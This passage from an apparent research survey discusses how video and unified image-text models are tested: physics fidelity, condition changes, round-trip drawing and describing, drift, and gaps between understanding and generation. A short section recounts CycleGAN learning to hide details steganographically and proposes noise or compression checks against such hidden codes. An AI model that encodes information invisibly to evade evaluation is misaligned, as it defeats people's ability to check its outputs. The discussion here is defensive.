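Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found faults in both the benchmark's prompts and its videos. Of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts. One described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck without indicating the ball's speed, and a generated ball stopped short. The new prompt says that the ball hits the duck, and the generator still has to work out what happens to them. The researchers wanted each prompt to work like an exam question, giving a person who also saw the first frame enough information to predict the outcome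 without being told. They also found that 59 videos, some of which had unclear prompts too, contained movement unrelated to the experiment, which the overlap measures had been counting.

They also changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the three overlaps between the generated film and the real one, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the same overlaps between the two real takes, then

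score = ¼ · (v₁/r₁ + v₂/r₂ + v₃/r₃ + r₄/v₄)

where v₄ and r₄ are the squared pixel differences, which go upside down because a smaller difference is better. Each fraction stops at 1.

Rädsch and colleagues tested six newer generators that start from one image. The corrected scores ran from 25.3 for P-Video to 34.8 for xAI's Grok Imagine Video. The order also changed, with Wan 2.2, an open generator, falling from first to third and P-Video from fourth to last.

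Prompt wording had a surprisingly large effect on scores. On the cleaned films, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 15.7 with the old prompts and 26.5 with new ones that followed OpenAI's advice, mainly because the camera stopped moving. Wan 2.2's score fell from 34.8 to 32.2. The benchmark therefore measures both physics and how well a generator follows camera instructions, and a change in wording can affect a score more than a change of generator.

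The test date can matter even more, so a commercial generator's score should be reported with its date as well as the generator's name. With the old prompts, Sora 2 scored 40.6 on the cleaned films in October 2025, soon after its release, and 15.7 in April 2026. The October score comes from a single run, but the drop is far larger than the variation between runs in April, which was under one point.

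Scores have risen since the first tests. The table gives corrected-benchmark results that *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) collected or measured in autumn 2026.

| Generator | Given one image | Given a video |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano with a "physical registry", best of ten candidates | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 | |
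| Magi-1 | 30.2 | 48.4 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 | |

The physical registry is a set of extra slots inside the generator that hold a separate network's forecast of how the scene will develop. Training then adjusts the slots to better match what happened in the real film. When Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano was given one image, the registry raised its score from 37.3 to 43.6, slightly above a sister model four times its size. Adding a step that compares ten half-finished films and completes one raised the score to 45.8. With shorter prompts, erasing the forecast from the slots cut the score from 36.0 to 16.8, so the generator was relying on it. This suggests that some of the earlier failures occurred because the generator had nowhere to store a prediction, though a single benchmark is weak evidence for that.

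Even 52 is far below 100, but part of the gap may not come from errors by the generators. The score compares each film with one recorded outcome, and Rädsch and colleagues concede that a generated film can be physically correct and still differ from it. Physics-IQ is also only partly a language test, because the starting frames contain much of the information.

### Asking for a particular gravity

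A film of a ball falling as it would on Earth can look plausible even if the prompt put the ball on the Moon. A viewer can judge plausibility from the film alone, but must compare the film with the prompt to judge its fidelity. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) test fidelity directly by prompting for a known physical value and recovering the value the film shows.

They wrote small simulations of five systems: a projectile, a pendulum, a bouncing ball, a weight on a spring and an object sliding down a slope. They varied two values for the pendulum and one for each of the other systems. For the projectile they varied gravity, setting it at 5, 7, 9.8, 12 and 15 m/s², and also at rarer values from 1.6 to 25 m/s². Each scene showed a single dark disc on an empty background. For each value, the generator received a first frame and a prompt that named the conditions, and continued the video.

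A tracking program then follows the disc and fits the physical law to its path. For something in free fall, the height at time t is

y = y₀ + v₀t − ½gt²

so the curvature of the path gives g. If the law fits badly (R² below 0.8), they count the film as unphysical and leave it out, but they report how often that happens.

With θ as the value requested and θ̂ as the value recovered, a generator is faithful to within ε if, for every value tested,

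E|θ̂ − θ| < ε

where E is the average over starting conditions. They also calculate a slope β, the steepness of the straight line that best fits the recovered values plotted against the requested ones. A generator that follows the request has β near 1, and one that pays no attention to it has β near 0. The slope alone doesn't establish faithfulness. A generator that always added 3 to the requested gravity would have a slope of exactly 1 and be wrong every time.

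Khanbayov and Kurban first checked their tracker on films from their own simulator. Over 203 measurements, the slope was 1.0001 and the average error was 0.3%. The tracker can therefore recover the value when it is present in the film, so it can't be the cause of a slope near 0, at least for clean films like these.

They tested three open generators, LTX-Video, CogVideoX-5B and DynamiCrafter, with at least five seeds for each value. These are the results for gravity in the ordinary range:

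| Generator | Films that fit the law | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video | 20% | −0.015 | −0.090 to 0.039 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 80% | 0.070 | −0.168 to 0.305 |
| DynamiCrafter | 64% | −0.025 | −0.466 to 0.480 |

None of the three models detectably followed the requested gravity. LTX-Video mostly left the disc hanging near where it started, even when the prompt called for extremely strong gravity and a violent acceleration downwards. The other two generally made the disc fall smoothly but by the wrong amount. In CogVideoX, gravity depended on the seed rather than the request. It was about 11.4 with one seed and about 7.1 with another, whether the request was for 5 or 15.

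Researchers had proposed two explanations for a generator that misses an unusual value. One is a pull towards a single common value θ₀, such as the Earth's gravity:

θ̂ = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

The other is that the generator sticks at the nearest value that it has often seen, θ_edge, so that θ̂ = min(θ, θ_edge). In both, the request alone determines the outcome. Khanbayov and Kurban's results instead suggested

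θ̂ = c(z) + ε

where z is the seed, c(z) is a value that belongs to that seed, and ε is now a small random error. Neither older explanation could predict the values that they held back from the fit, in any of the eight combinations of generator and physical value with enough usable films to analyse.

Random noise would also contradict the older explanations, so they measured the share of the variation that the seed accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). On gravity, the share was 0.92 for CogVideoX but only 0.34 for DynamiCrafter. DynamiCrafter reached 0.997 on the bouncing ball, but there both generators produced nearly perfect bounces in almost every usable film whatever the request, which looks more like a shared default than a value the seed selects. The evidence that the seed sets the value is therefore strong for CogVideoX on gravity and less consistent elsewhere.

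Averaging over seeds can hide these errors. The average of 11.4 and 7.1 is about 9.3, close to the Earth's 9.8, so a benchmark that reported the average would suggest that the generator produces roughly normal gravity, although neither film shows it.

A disc on an empty background gives no scale, so a request for 9.8 metres per second squared may have no definite meaning in pixels. This seems a fair objection to the absolute errors, but it doesn't explain the slopes, because at any scale a disc should fall faster on Jupiter than on the Moon. Over all nine requested gravities, the rank correlation between requested and recovered values was −0.27 for LTX-Video and 0.05 for CogVideoX, so neither model preserved the order. DynamiCrafter did no better when Khanbayov and Kurban gave it a first and a middle frame from the simulation, which show how far the disc should have fallen, and it produced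 almost no fall.

Most of the other limits concern how far the results generalize. All three generators are fairly small open models, and newer versions exist. The plain scenes look nothing like the films the generators were trained on. In 10 of the 18 combinations of generator and physical value, no film fitted the law. Some of these cases arose because DynamiCrafter's films last only 16 frames, which is too short for a full pendulum swing. Only LTX-Video's gravity result was precise enough to show no response to the request, and LTX-Video mostly failed to make the disc fall. The interval for CogVideoX includes a slope of 0.3, so it may have responded weakly.

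Khanbayov and Kurban also had a small judge model rate 630 of the films from 1 to 5 for physical plausibility. Its ratings were almost unrelated to how well the tracker could fit a law to the motion. It gave 5 to a film that dissolved into texture and 1 to a clean fall. A better judge would presumably avoid those mistakes, but no judge could detect the wrong gravity without knowing what the prompt specified.

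*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of scale by measuring ratios. An object launched at 45 degrees that lands at its starting height should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever the gravity or the size of the picture. Two pendulums of equal length should swing in step even if one weight is heavier. Across 40 such tasks and 1,280 films, the best of eight generators scored 57.76 out of 100, which includes a small mark for keeping objects visible and continuous.

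Gravity cancels out in this kind of test, so CogVideoX's fall at 11.4 could pass and still be wrong for a prompt about the Moon. Tests of physical law and tests of the request therefore catch different failures. A generator could also fail the other way, with a fall that speeds up when the prompt calls for it but follows a path no real object would take.

### Changing one condition

PhysWeep's prompts specify a number, which is unusual in a description. *SciWorldBench* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) changes an ordinary condition instead. An orange floats in water because its peel holds air, and a peeled orange sinks. The two prompts differ only in whether the orange is peeled, and neither mentions the outcome. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 made the orange float in both videos.

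The benchmark has 222 such pairs, from mechanics to biology. A judge model evaluates each film without being told which condition the film was supposed to show, and a pair passes only if both films have the right outcome.

| Generator | Single films right | Pairs right | Same outcome in both films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 53.8% | 24.8% | 55.7% |
| Kling 3.0 | 45.0% | 15.8% | 66.9% |
| Wan 3.0 | 43.2% | 12.6% | 74.0% |
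| MiniMax H3 | 39.9% | 7.2% | 84.3% |
| Wan 2.2 (5B) | 16.2% | 1.4% | 91.7% |

The last column covers only pairs in which both films showed a clear outcome. A generator that made every orange float would get half of the single films right, so the figure for pairs is more informative than the 53.8% for single films.

In half the pairs the two films start from the same frame, and only the words differ. Seedance got 18.9% of those pairs right, compared with 30.6% when the first frame also showed the difference. The same-frame pairs come closest to a test of reading, and nine of the ten generators did worse on them than on the others.

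Yang and colleagues used the same seed for both films in a pair so that chance would not create a difference between them. If the seed strongly influences how things move, as it did in CogVideoX, this choice may also have made identical outcomes more common. Running each prompt with several seeds would show how much of the repetition comes from the generator and how much from the shared seed.

A generator might repeat an outcome because it can't work out what should happen, or because it can't produce an unfamiliar event. To separate these causes, Yang and colleagues added the right outcome to the prompts and reran six open generators. The average share of correct pairs rose from 5.6% to 19.5%, and MiniMax H3, the best of the six, improved from 7.2% to 33.3%. So working out the outcome was part of the difficulty, but the generators still failed most pairs when the prompt included the answer.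 When asked to state the outcomes in words, Cosmos 3 Super got both right in 63.1% of pairs, but its films showed both correctly in only 9.0%.

### Chains of events and things out of sight

Many descriptions involve more than one step, as in "the ball knocked over the first domino, and the last one rang the bell". A generator can get the ending right without showing the steps that led to it. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 50 simulated scenes in which each event triggers the next, and tested nine open generators on them. When the prompt described only the starting scene, the overlap between generated and simulated movement averaged 0.194 ignoring timing, and 0.043 when each frame had to match.

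The drop is large, but the frame-by-frame measure is harsh. A chain of dominoes that falls correctly but half a second late would lose most of its marks. Li and colleagues also asked which events had happened and in what order. Describing the whole chain in the prompt helped the generators include the right events, but the movement remained a poor match. Many films failed before causation could be tested, because objects didn't stay the same or the first event never happened.

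They also changed one thing at a time, for example by deleting an object or altering its mass. A change of mass is invisible in the first frame, so the generator can get this information only from the text. The new video should change only the events that depend on that object, and the generators were weak at this. A different video is not enough, since a new random seed would also produce one.

A description can also be true of things that the camera doesn't show. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat that jumps onto a bed. The camera turns away as the cat starts to move, and when the camera later turns back, the cat should be on the bed. Across 9,600 films from 23 generators, things that came back into view were typically in the same state as when the camera turned away, as if the event had paused.

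Making the generator bigger didn't solve the problem. The larger version of Wan, with 14 billion parameters instead of 1.3 billion, scored 0.62 on whether objects were in the right state when they came back into view, slightly below the smaller version's 0.66. Generators failed mostly when an object had to change in place, and less often when it had to move.

If a generator never turns the camera away, or never brings the cat back, the test is incomplete and the film can't be judged. Lu and colleagues therefore score separately whether the camera moved as the prompt required and whether the object returned clearly enough to judge. They mark the object's final state only in films where it returned clearly enough.

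## Converting to a picture and back again

Comparing a picture with a sentence is hard to automate because a judge model has to read the picture correctly. A round trip converts the input into another modality and back, so the tester can compare two things of the same kind. For example, a system draws "a suitcase left of a banana" and describes its own drawing, and the tester compares the description with the original words. The trip can also start from a picture, which the system describes and then redraws from the description.

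### What can survive the trip

Call the original sentence X, the picture P and the returned sentence Y. If the describing step receives only the picture, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; P)

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The returned sentence can't contain more information about the original sentence than the picture does. Suppose half of all requests are for a red cup and half for a blue one, and the system draws only in black and white. The pictures contain no information about the colour, so no describer can name it correctly more than half the time on average.

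However, a describer can answer correctly without any information from the picture. If nine requests in ten are for a red cup, one that always answers "red" will be right 90% of the time, even with black-and-white pictures. So a single matching detail is weak evidence, and the tester needs to check whether the returned sentence changes when the original does.

The inequality no longer holds if the describing step has access to the request, as it might when both conversions happen in one conversation. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems*, avoided this by running each step in a separate session with no memory of the others. The inequality also doesn't restrict how the picture carries the information, so a picture with the request written across it would allow the request to be recovered perfectly.

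### One trip, marked with questions

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) built UniCycle, a round-trip test for unified models, which both interpret and generate images. A model draws a picture from a prompt and then answers questions about its own picture. A separate judge model checks the answers against the prompt and reference answers, so it only needs to read text. The test has 1,401 items. The score below is the share of prompts on which the model gets every question right. The last column shows results on TIIF, the prompt-following test that UniCycle is based on, averaged over short and long prompts.

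| Model | UniCycle | TIIF |
|---|---|---|
| UniCorn | 46.5 | 73.8 |
| UniCorn, trained with a larger model's help | 40.0 | 74.4 |
| Bagel | 36.6 | 71.4 |
| Show-o2 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Janus-Pro | 9.9 | 63.2 |

Show-o2 and Janus-Pro follow prompts about equally well according to TIIF, but Janus-Pro does far worse on the round trip, probably because it interprets its own pictures poorly.

UniCorn is Bagel, an open unified model, trained further on its own output. Bagel generated 5,000 prompts, drew eight pictures for each and scored them. In one of the exercises that Han and colleagues made from this material, the model learns to recover the prompt from its best picture, which is the second half of a round trip. Some of UniCorn's 9.9-point gain could therefore come from better reading of its own pictures. When a larger outside model supplied the training material, the result was slightly better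 on TIIF but 6.5 points worse on UniCycle. Han and colleagues infer that self-training coordinates drawing and reading better. Self-training could also have taught the model to recognize its own drawing habits, which wouldn't help anyone else read the pictures. Having a different model answer the questions would help settle this.

Zhang and colleagues started instead with pictures from existing benchmarks, each paired with a question and a known answer. A unified model described each picture, drew a new one from its description, and answered the question by looking at the new picture. The researchers then repeated the test on a subset of the items with another system doing either the describing or the drawing. The first two columns of figures are average accuracy over four benchmarks, and the last two are changes, in percentage points, on the benchmark of text-heavy images.

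| Model | Original picture | Redrawn picture | Change with another describer | Change with another drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGen2 | 70.2% | 53.4% | −1.5 | +12.1 |
| Bagel | 74.3% | 53.0% | −0.5 | +13.1 |
| Ovis-U1 | 73.1% | 48.7% | +2.0 | +34.9 |
| Show-o2 | 63.3% | 46.6% | +1.0 | +29.3 |
| Janus-Pro | 58.8% | 44.4% | −3.0 | +21.2 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 73.9% | 44.1% | −2.5 | +38.9 |

Every model lost accuracy, and UniWorld-V1 fell from second on the original pictures to last on the redrawn ones. The replacements show that most of the avoidable loss on text-heavy images happened in the drawing step. The cause is less clear on a benchmark of mathematical pictures, because a new drawer added between 0 and 13.6 points.

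A test that uses only a model's own pictures can't separate the two steps in this way. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) makes a similar point about models that draw a picture to help solve a problem. If a model fails, it may have drawn a poor picture or misread the picture, so the study also gives models pictures they didn't draw.

### Repeating the trip

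If a system keeps a detail in 90% of conversions, and the conversions are independent, the detail survives one round trip 81% of the time. It survives five round trips, or ten conversions, about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Repeating the round trip magnifies small differences between systems.

| Detail kept at each conversion | After one round trip | After five round trips |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 90% |
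| 95% | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% |
| 80% | 64% | 11% |

Mollah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) named the test in *The Telephone Game* after the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line. They ran seven systems on 400 pictures with captions, starting one chain of conversions from each caption and another from each picture. At each step they measured how similar the current item was to the first, using embedding models, which turn texts or images into vectors.

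In the chains that began with a caption, the best systems started with a similarity of about 0.65 to 0.70 between the original and returned sentences. Bagel was still at about 0.65 at the end. VILA-U fell below 0.40, although it had done well on tests of a single conversion. In one of these chains, the one with the suitcase and the banana, the first picture was correct, but by the third, after five conversions, the suitcase was no longer convincing. In other chains a brown bus turned yellow, four clocks became a great many, a baseball bat became a spoon, and a city appeared around an empty road.

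People also ranked the systems' outputs after a single conversion, without knowing which system had produced which. Their rankings had an absolute correlation above 0.80 with the similarity scores from the chains, compared with 0.75 for the single-step GenEval score. Mollah and colleagues argue that scores from repeated conversions reflect human judgment better than single-step scores. They may be right, but with seven systems, such a small difference could easily be chance.

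In *LatentUMM*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the drift by training Bagel to draw pictures whose vectors stay close to the request's vector. They measured the drift on 1,000 samples as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the first vector and the latest.

| Model | One conversion | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 0.89 | 1.15 | 1.46 | 1.82 |
| Bagel after the training | 0.79 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1.25 |

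The training seems to help, but there are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The vectors come from the same embedding model that guided the training, so the test favours the trained version. The errors are also strangely large. Unrelated vectors would have a cosine near 0 and an error near 1, but an error of 1.82 means that the vectors point in nearly opposite directions, and a loss of detail doesn't explain that. On Unified-Bench, a consistency test that uses four other embedding models, the overall score rose only from 0.835 to 0.840.

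### When the ends match but the picture is wrong

The describer may restore a lost detail from its prior. Suppose each conversion drops "the bus is yellow" one time in ten, as before, but a conversion also adds the detail three times in ten when it is missing, because yellow buses are common in the training data. If s is the chance that the detail is present, the next conversion changes it to

s′ = 0.9s + 0.3(1 − s)

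which settles at 75%. After ten conversions the detail is present 75.2% of the time if the original sentence contained it, and 74.5% of the time if it didn't. The detail seems to survive much better than the 35% calculated earlier, but finding it at the end reveals almost nothing about the original sentence.

Arend Hintze and two colleagues ran much longer chains, alternating for 100 rounds between Stable Diffusion XL, which generated pictures, and LLaVA, which described them. Creative Bloq's *Turns out AI is even less creative than we thought* reports that the pictures ended up as one of 12 recurring visual motifs. According to Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026), this happened however varied the starting prompts were and however much randomness the researchers allowed. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* reports similar results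 with four generators and four describers. In loops of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled after about 100, though some later jumped to a different generic motif. Hintze thinks this happens largely because the training data is biased towards the things people usually photograph.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, used the same drift to find out which concepts a system associates with each other. From 150 common concepts they formed 11,175 pairs, such as a cow and a Coke. They ran 400 of the pairs through GPT-4o and DALL-E 3, with five rounds per game and three games per pair. Their measure is the share of the resulting descriptions that still contain both concepts:

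F(A, B) = (descriptions with both A and B) / (games × rounds)

In 246 of the 400 pairs, at least one concept went missing over the 15 rounds. If the rounds were independent, a failure rate of only about 6% per round would produce the same result.

F barely correlated with how similar the two concepts were in meaning (0.05) or in appearance (−0.18). Zhao and colleagues treat F as a measure of how strongly the system connects the concepts. This is plausible, but a low F could also mean that the system draws one of the concepts badly even when it appears alone. When the starting description contained a single concept, that concept disappeared or changed in 26.4% of five-round games.

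The two conversions can also share an error. If a system confused left and right in both directions, it would draw the suitcase to the right of the banana and then describe it as on the left. The two sentences would match, and only someone who looked at the picture would notice. Using a different describer makes this less likely but may not remove every shared error. Zhao and colleagues ran the same 400 pairs on systems from the Chinese companies StepFun and Alibaba, and the F scores of any two of the three systems correlated at about 0.5, so systems from different companies tend to lose some of the same combinations.

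A picture can also carry details that people can't see. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a system trained to convert aerial photographs into maps and then recover the original photographs. One photograph showed a white roof with black dots. The map showed that area as solid grey, but the dots reappeared in the same places in the reconstructed photograph.

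Many photographs fit the same map, so no ordinary map could have met the training goal of recovering the original photograph. The system had learned to hide the missing details in a faint, fine-grained pattern. JPEG compression ruined the recovery, and so did random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, which is too little for a person to notice. Blurrier noise had much less effect, although it changes the kind of large-scale content that people see as the map. The information bound still held, because the map did contain the details.

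Two systems trained separately have had no opportunity to develop a code like this. The risk is greater for models such as UniCorn and LatentUMM, which learned from their own pictures. CycleGAN converted images to images, but something similar can happen with words when a round trip starts from a picture. In one game, a program sends a message about an object and another program reconstructs the object from it. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) found that some objects were reconstructed correctly even though the messages were wrong. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) describes programs that sometimes used "tree" to mean the ground, which their partners could still act on but an English speaker would misunderstand.

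### When the ends differ but the picture is right

An accurate description of a picture may leave out what the original request asked for. If the request is for a brown bus on a wet street and the picture shows exactly that, "commuters waiting in the rain" could be an accurate description. It would omit the bus even though both conversions were accurate. People also leave things out, as the captions for the photograph of the man in the yellow tie showed. A similarity score counts this kind of omission as lost meaning.

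Zhang and colleagues' test has the same weakness, because the model writes its description before it knows the question. Suppose the question is about the number on a door. A description that leaves out the number can be true, but the model will then probably draw a door with a different number or none.

Some of the original content may be impossible to recover. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the request describes someone setting down a glass, putting a spoon in it, laying a napkin on the rim and adding red dice. Bagel drew the scene correctly but got the order of the steps wrong when it described its picture. A single still picture of the finished arrangement can't show the full order, though a viewer can work out that the napkin was there before any dice resting on it. A model describing such a picture could get the whole order right only by guessing part of it.

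Round trips that start from a picture have the opposite difficulty. Many pictures fit the same description, so a system could describe a photograph truthfully, draw the description faithfully and still produce a very different picture. The system would lose marks if the two pictures were compared directly, but with Zhang and colleagues' questions it would lose marks only if the difference changed an answer.

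### Checking the trip

Unusual details are harder to guess, so a brown bus is a better test than a yellow one. A pair of requests that differ only in the colour of the bus is better still, because a describer that guesses the most likely colour will give the same answer for both. But a left-right pair wouldn't expose a system that swaps the two directions both when drawing and when describing, because the second error would undo the first.

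Collecting several independent descriptions reduces omissions. If a describer mentions a visible detail 60% of the time, five independent descriptions will all miss it only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Asking about the detail is more direct, but the wording of the question can give away part of the answer.

To guard against hidden codes, the tester can compress the picture or add slight noise before the describing step. If the returned sentence gets much worse while the picture looks the same to a person, the describer was relying on details people can't see.

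People still need to look at the picture in the middle. The people who described the astronaut and fox pictures for Surge without seeing the prompt were doing the second half of a round trip. Checking every picture by hand would remove the convenience of round trips, but a sample is enough to estimate the error rate. If people examine 100 trips whose ends match and find a wrong picture in eight of them, about 8% of the passes are false. The sample should also include trips whose ends differ, to find out how many of those pictures were right.

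## Cases where knowing and drawing come apart

A system that draws the wrong picture may still have understood the request. A tester can check by asking for the same answer twice, once in words and once as a picture. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with GapEval, a set of 646 questions for unified models. Each question has two matching prompts, such as "Who is he?" and "Generate an image of him." Another kind of question gives the model a picture of three ducks and two birds and has it swap the numbers, either by writing "two ducks and three birds" or by drawing them. A judge model marked the answers, and it agreed with people on 92% of a sample of 200.

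Wang and colleagues published how often each model answered correctly in words, in a picture, and in both. The last two columns below, calculated from those figures, give the chance that a model was right in words, first for the questions it drew correctly and then for those it drew wrongly.

| Model and kind of question | Right as a picture | Right in words | Right in words when the picture was right | Right in words when the picture was wrong |
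|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1, world knowledge | 68% | 96% | 98% | 91% |
| Bagel, world knowledge | 59% | 88% | 89% | 87% |
| GPT-Image-1, reasoning | 56% | 73% | 91% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, reasoning | 31% | 61% | 42% | 70% |
| Bagel, reasoning | 5% | 36% | 46% | 35% |
| OmniGen2, editing instructions | 56% | 10% | 7% | 13% |

If a picture tested the same knowledge as a written answer, a model would be right in words much more often when its picture was right than when it was wrong. GPT-Image-1 came close to this pattern on reasoning, so a wrong picture from it is some evidence that it lacked the knowledge. A wrong picture from Bagel is almost no evidence of that. On world knowledge, the models usually answered correctly in words but still drew the answer wrongly, perhaps because naming the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* is easier than drawing a face that a judge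 will accept as his.

The table also weakens the opposite inference, that a correct picture shows understanding. OmniGen2 carried out more than half of the requested edits but rarely described them correctly, though it may have misread the written question. Gemini was less likely to answer correctly in words when its picture was correct, which is hard to explain.

These figures need some caution. In the published examples, OpenAI's written answers came from GPT-5-mini, so the GPT-Image-1 rows may compare two different models. The published figures for another model, UniPic2, are impossible because they show more reasoning questions answered correctly in both words and pictures than in pictures overall. The gap between words and pictures also doesn't always appear. UniWorld-V1 got about 93% of world knowledge questions right in each form.

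Wang and colleagues then retrained three models on about 100 altered facts, for instance by swapping "banana" for "apple" in captions, using either reading or drawing exercises. After the reading exercises, Bagel scored 0.62 on reading the altered facts, but its drawings hardly changed. After the drawing exercises, Show-o, another unified model, scored 0.89 on drawing them, but its reading hardly changed. When the researchers taught the models facts they had lacked, a little of the learning did carry over between reading and drawing.

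Bagel's result follows partly from its design, which keeps separate copies of many parameters for reading and drawing. The scores are also rough, because only about 20 facts were left for testing. Still, a person who learned from photographs what a rambutan looks like could make some attempt at drawing one without separate lessons.

### Writing the answer as an image

Drawing a face is difficult even for someone who knows whose face it is. A test can avoid this difficulty by asking for an image of the written answer. *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with VGUBench, which puts 2,164 questions from nine text-only benchmarks to seven open unified models. Each model answered each question once in text and once as an image with white letters on a black background. In a control task, the models received the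 correct answer and only had to write it out as an image. Three image generators also did the two image tasks.

A judge model marked each result for correctness from 0 to 5. The table gives the average marks as percentages of full marks.

| Model | Answer in text | Answer as an image | Copying a given answer as an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniLIP | 84.1 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| BLIP3o | 83.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
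| Bagel | 77.0 | 0.2 | 11.3 |
| Janus-Pro | 56.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-Image (image generator) | not tested | 6.5 | 48.4 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the unified models render text well and that the collapse comes from poor alignment between the two forms of output. Their own figures contradict this, since the best copying score among the seven unified models was only 11.3, from Bagel. A model that can't copy "photosynthesis" onto a black background will also fail to answer with it, whether or not its knowledge reaches the drawing stage. The models did better on legibility, where UniLIP scored 85 on the copying task, but legible text is no use as an answer if it spells the wrong thing.

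The researchers also point out that a model's score for copying an answer hardly correlated with its score for answering the same question, with correlations for individual models ranging from −0.09 to 0.12. But when nearly every score on both tasks is zero, there is very little variation to correlate.

Qwen-Image is the clearest case in which bad lettering can't fully explain the failures, since it copied answers far better than it produced them. But it generates only images, so the test has no text answers from it to show what it knew.

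VGUBench tests whether a model can move an answer from one form of output to another, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model can draw. An image of the word "Paris" contains the answer but doesn't depict the city. The model does have to work out the word first, though, unlike WordsEye with its 3D letters. Jiang and colleagues left out closed commercial models because they couldn't examine how those work, so the results don't apply to the systems that write best.

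### Conduction aphasia

Han and colleagues, who built UniCorn, say a unified model has "conduction aphasia" when it interprets pictures well but can't use that ability to draw. They borrowed the term from a language disorder in which people understand speech but have trouble repeating it. In their example, a model correctly points out what is wrong with a picture of a scene but then fails to draw the same scene.

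The training method gives some evidence that Bagel already had the knowledge. Bagel learned only from its own output, so no outside picture could have taught it what seven frogs look like. Yet its score for drawing the right number of things rose from 70.4 to 83.5, and its score for writing text in images rose from 24.4 to 46.8. On a test of pictures that require world knowledge, it went from 50 to 55. At least some of Bagel's earlier failures must therefore have happened despite an ability it already had.

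Choosing the best of eight attempts could explain part of this, since it teaches a model to do regularly what it previously did by luck. But Bagel itself identified the lucky attempts, and that ability is also a form of knowledge.

In one control experiment, Han and colleagues trained Bagel on drawing alone, leaving out the full method's exercises in describing and judging pictures. Its score for following short prompts when drawing still rose slightly, from 71.0 to 72.3. But its score on a test of picture perception fell from 1,685 to 311, a loss that testing only its drawing would have missed.

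In *STBridge*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a gap between knowing and drawing in picture editing. They gave Bagel 400 pictures with editing instructions and asked it both to describe each edited picture and to produce it. The descriptions and pictures often disagreed about details. In one case, the description included a vintage bicycle leaning against a wall, but the picture had no bicycle. In another, the picture correctly turned into a watercolour, but the description didn't mention the change.

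They then trained Bagel to write the description first and draw from it, like a built-in version of the rewriters that many image generators use. Its score rose by 21 points on RISE, a benchmark with requests such as drawing a sapling as it will look in ten years, but by only 1.2 on the test of world knowledge. This training used more than 250,000 outside examples, with descriptions written by another company's model, so the improvement is weaker evidence than UniCorn's that Bagel already had the knowledge.

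### Drawing without having seen

Some language models trained without images can draw by writing a program that places circles, lines and other shapes. CLOWNS had never received a picture of a clown either, but Simmons had supplied its drawing routines by hand, whereas a language model has to find suitable shapes itself.

In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues followed up a 2023 report by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, in which GPT-4 wrote code that drew a unicorn. They tested two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and the version of GPT-4 that accepts only text. Each model had to write code in four programming languages to draw 1,500 arrangements of shapes, 1,000 common objects and 1,000 scenes described in photograph captions.

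Sharma and colleagues scored each drawing by using CLIP to rank all captions of the same kind by how well they fitted it, then noting the rank of the correct one. Random drawings would put the correct caption halfway down the list on average. The models did better than that, but their results got worse as the subjects became more complex. CLIP is a poor judge of who is doing what to whom, but its rankings agreed fairly well with people's (a correlation of 0.82). The models could draw a car-shaped birthday cake and a row of bicycles, but had trouble with textures, digits, exact shapes, and objects that should touch.

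In one study, researchers told a model that its code didn't accurately represent the subject and asked how it could do better, without showing it the picture. After 20 rounds of this, GPT-3.5 drew almost as well as GPT-4. Revising repeatedly also worked better than choosing the best of 20 separate attempts, so the model could draw better than a single bad attempt suggested.

The same models did badly at the reverse task of identifying drawings. People drew objects and scenes in a simple drawing program that recorded their strokes as code, and the models had to pick the right label for each from five options.

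| Model | 162 drawings of objects | 113 drawings of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 13.6% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% |

Only GPT-3.5's result on scenes is clearly better than guessing. GPT-4 could draw things it couldn't recognize in other people's drawings. Duval's students also found it easier to produce a graph than to read one. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, though, because a freehand drawing becomes a long list of strokes, which is much harder to read than a tidy program.

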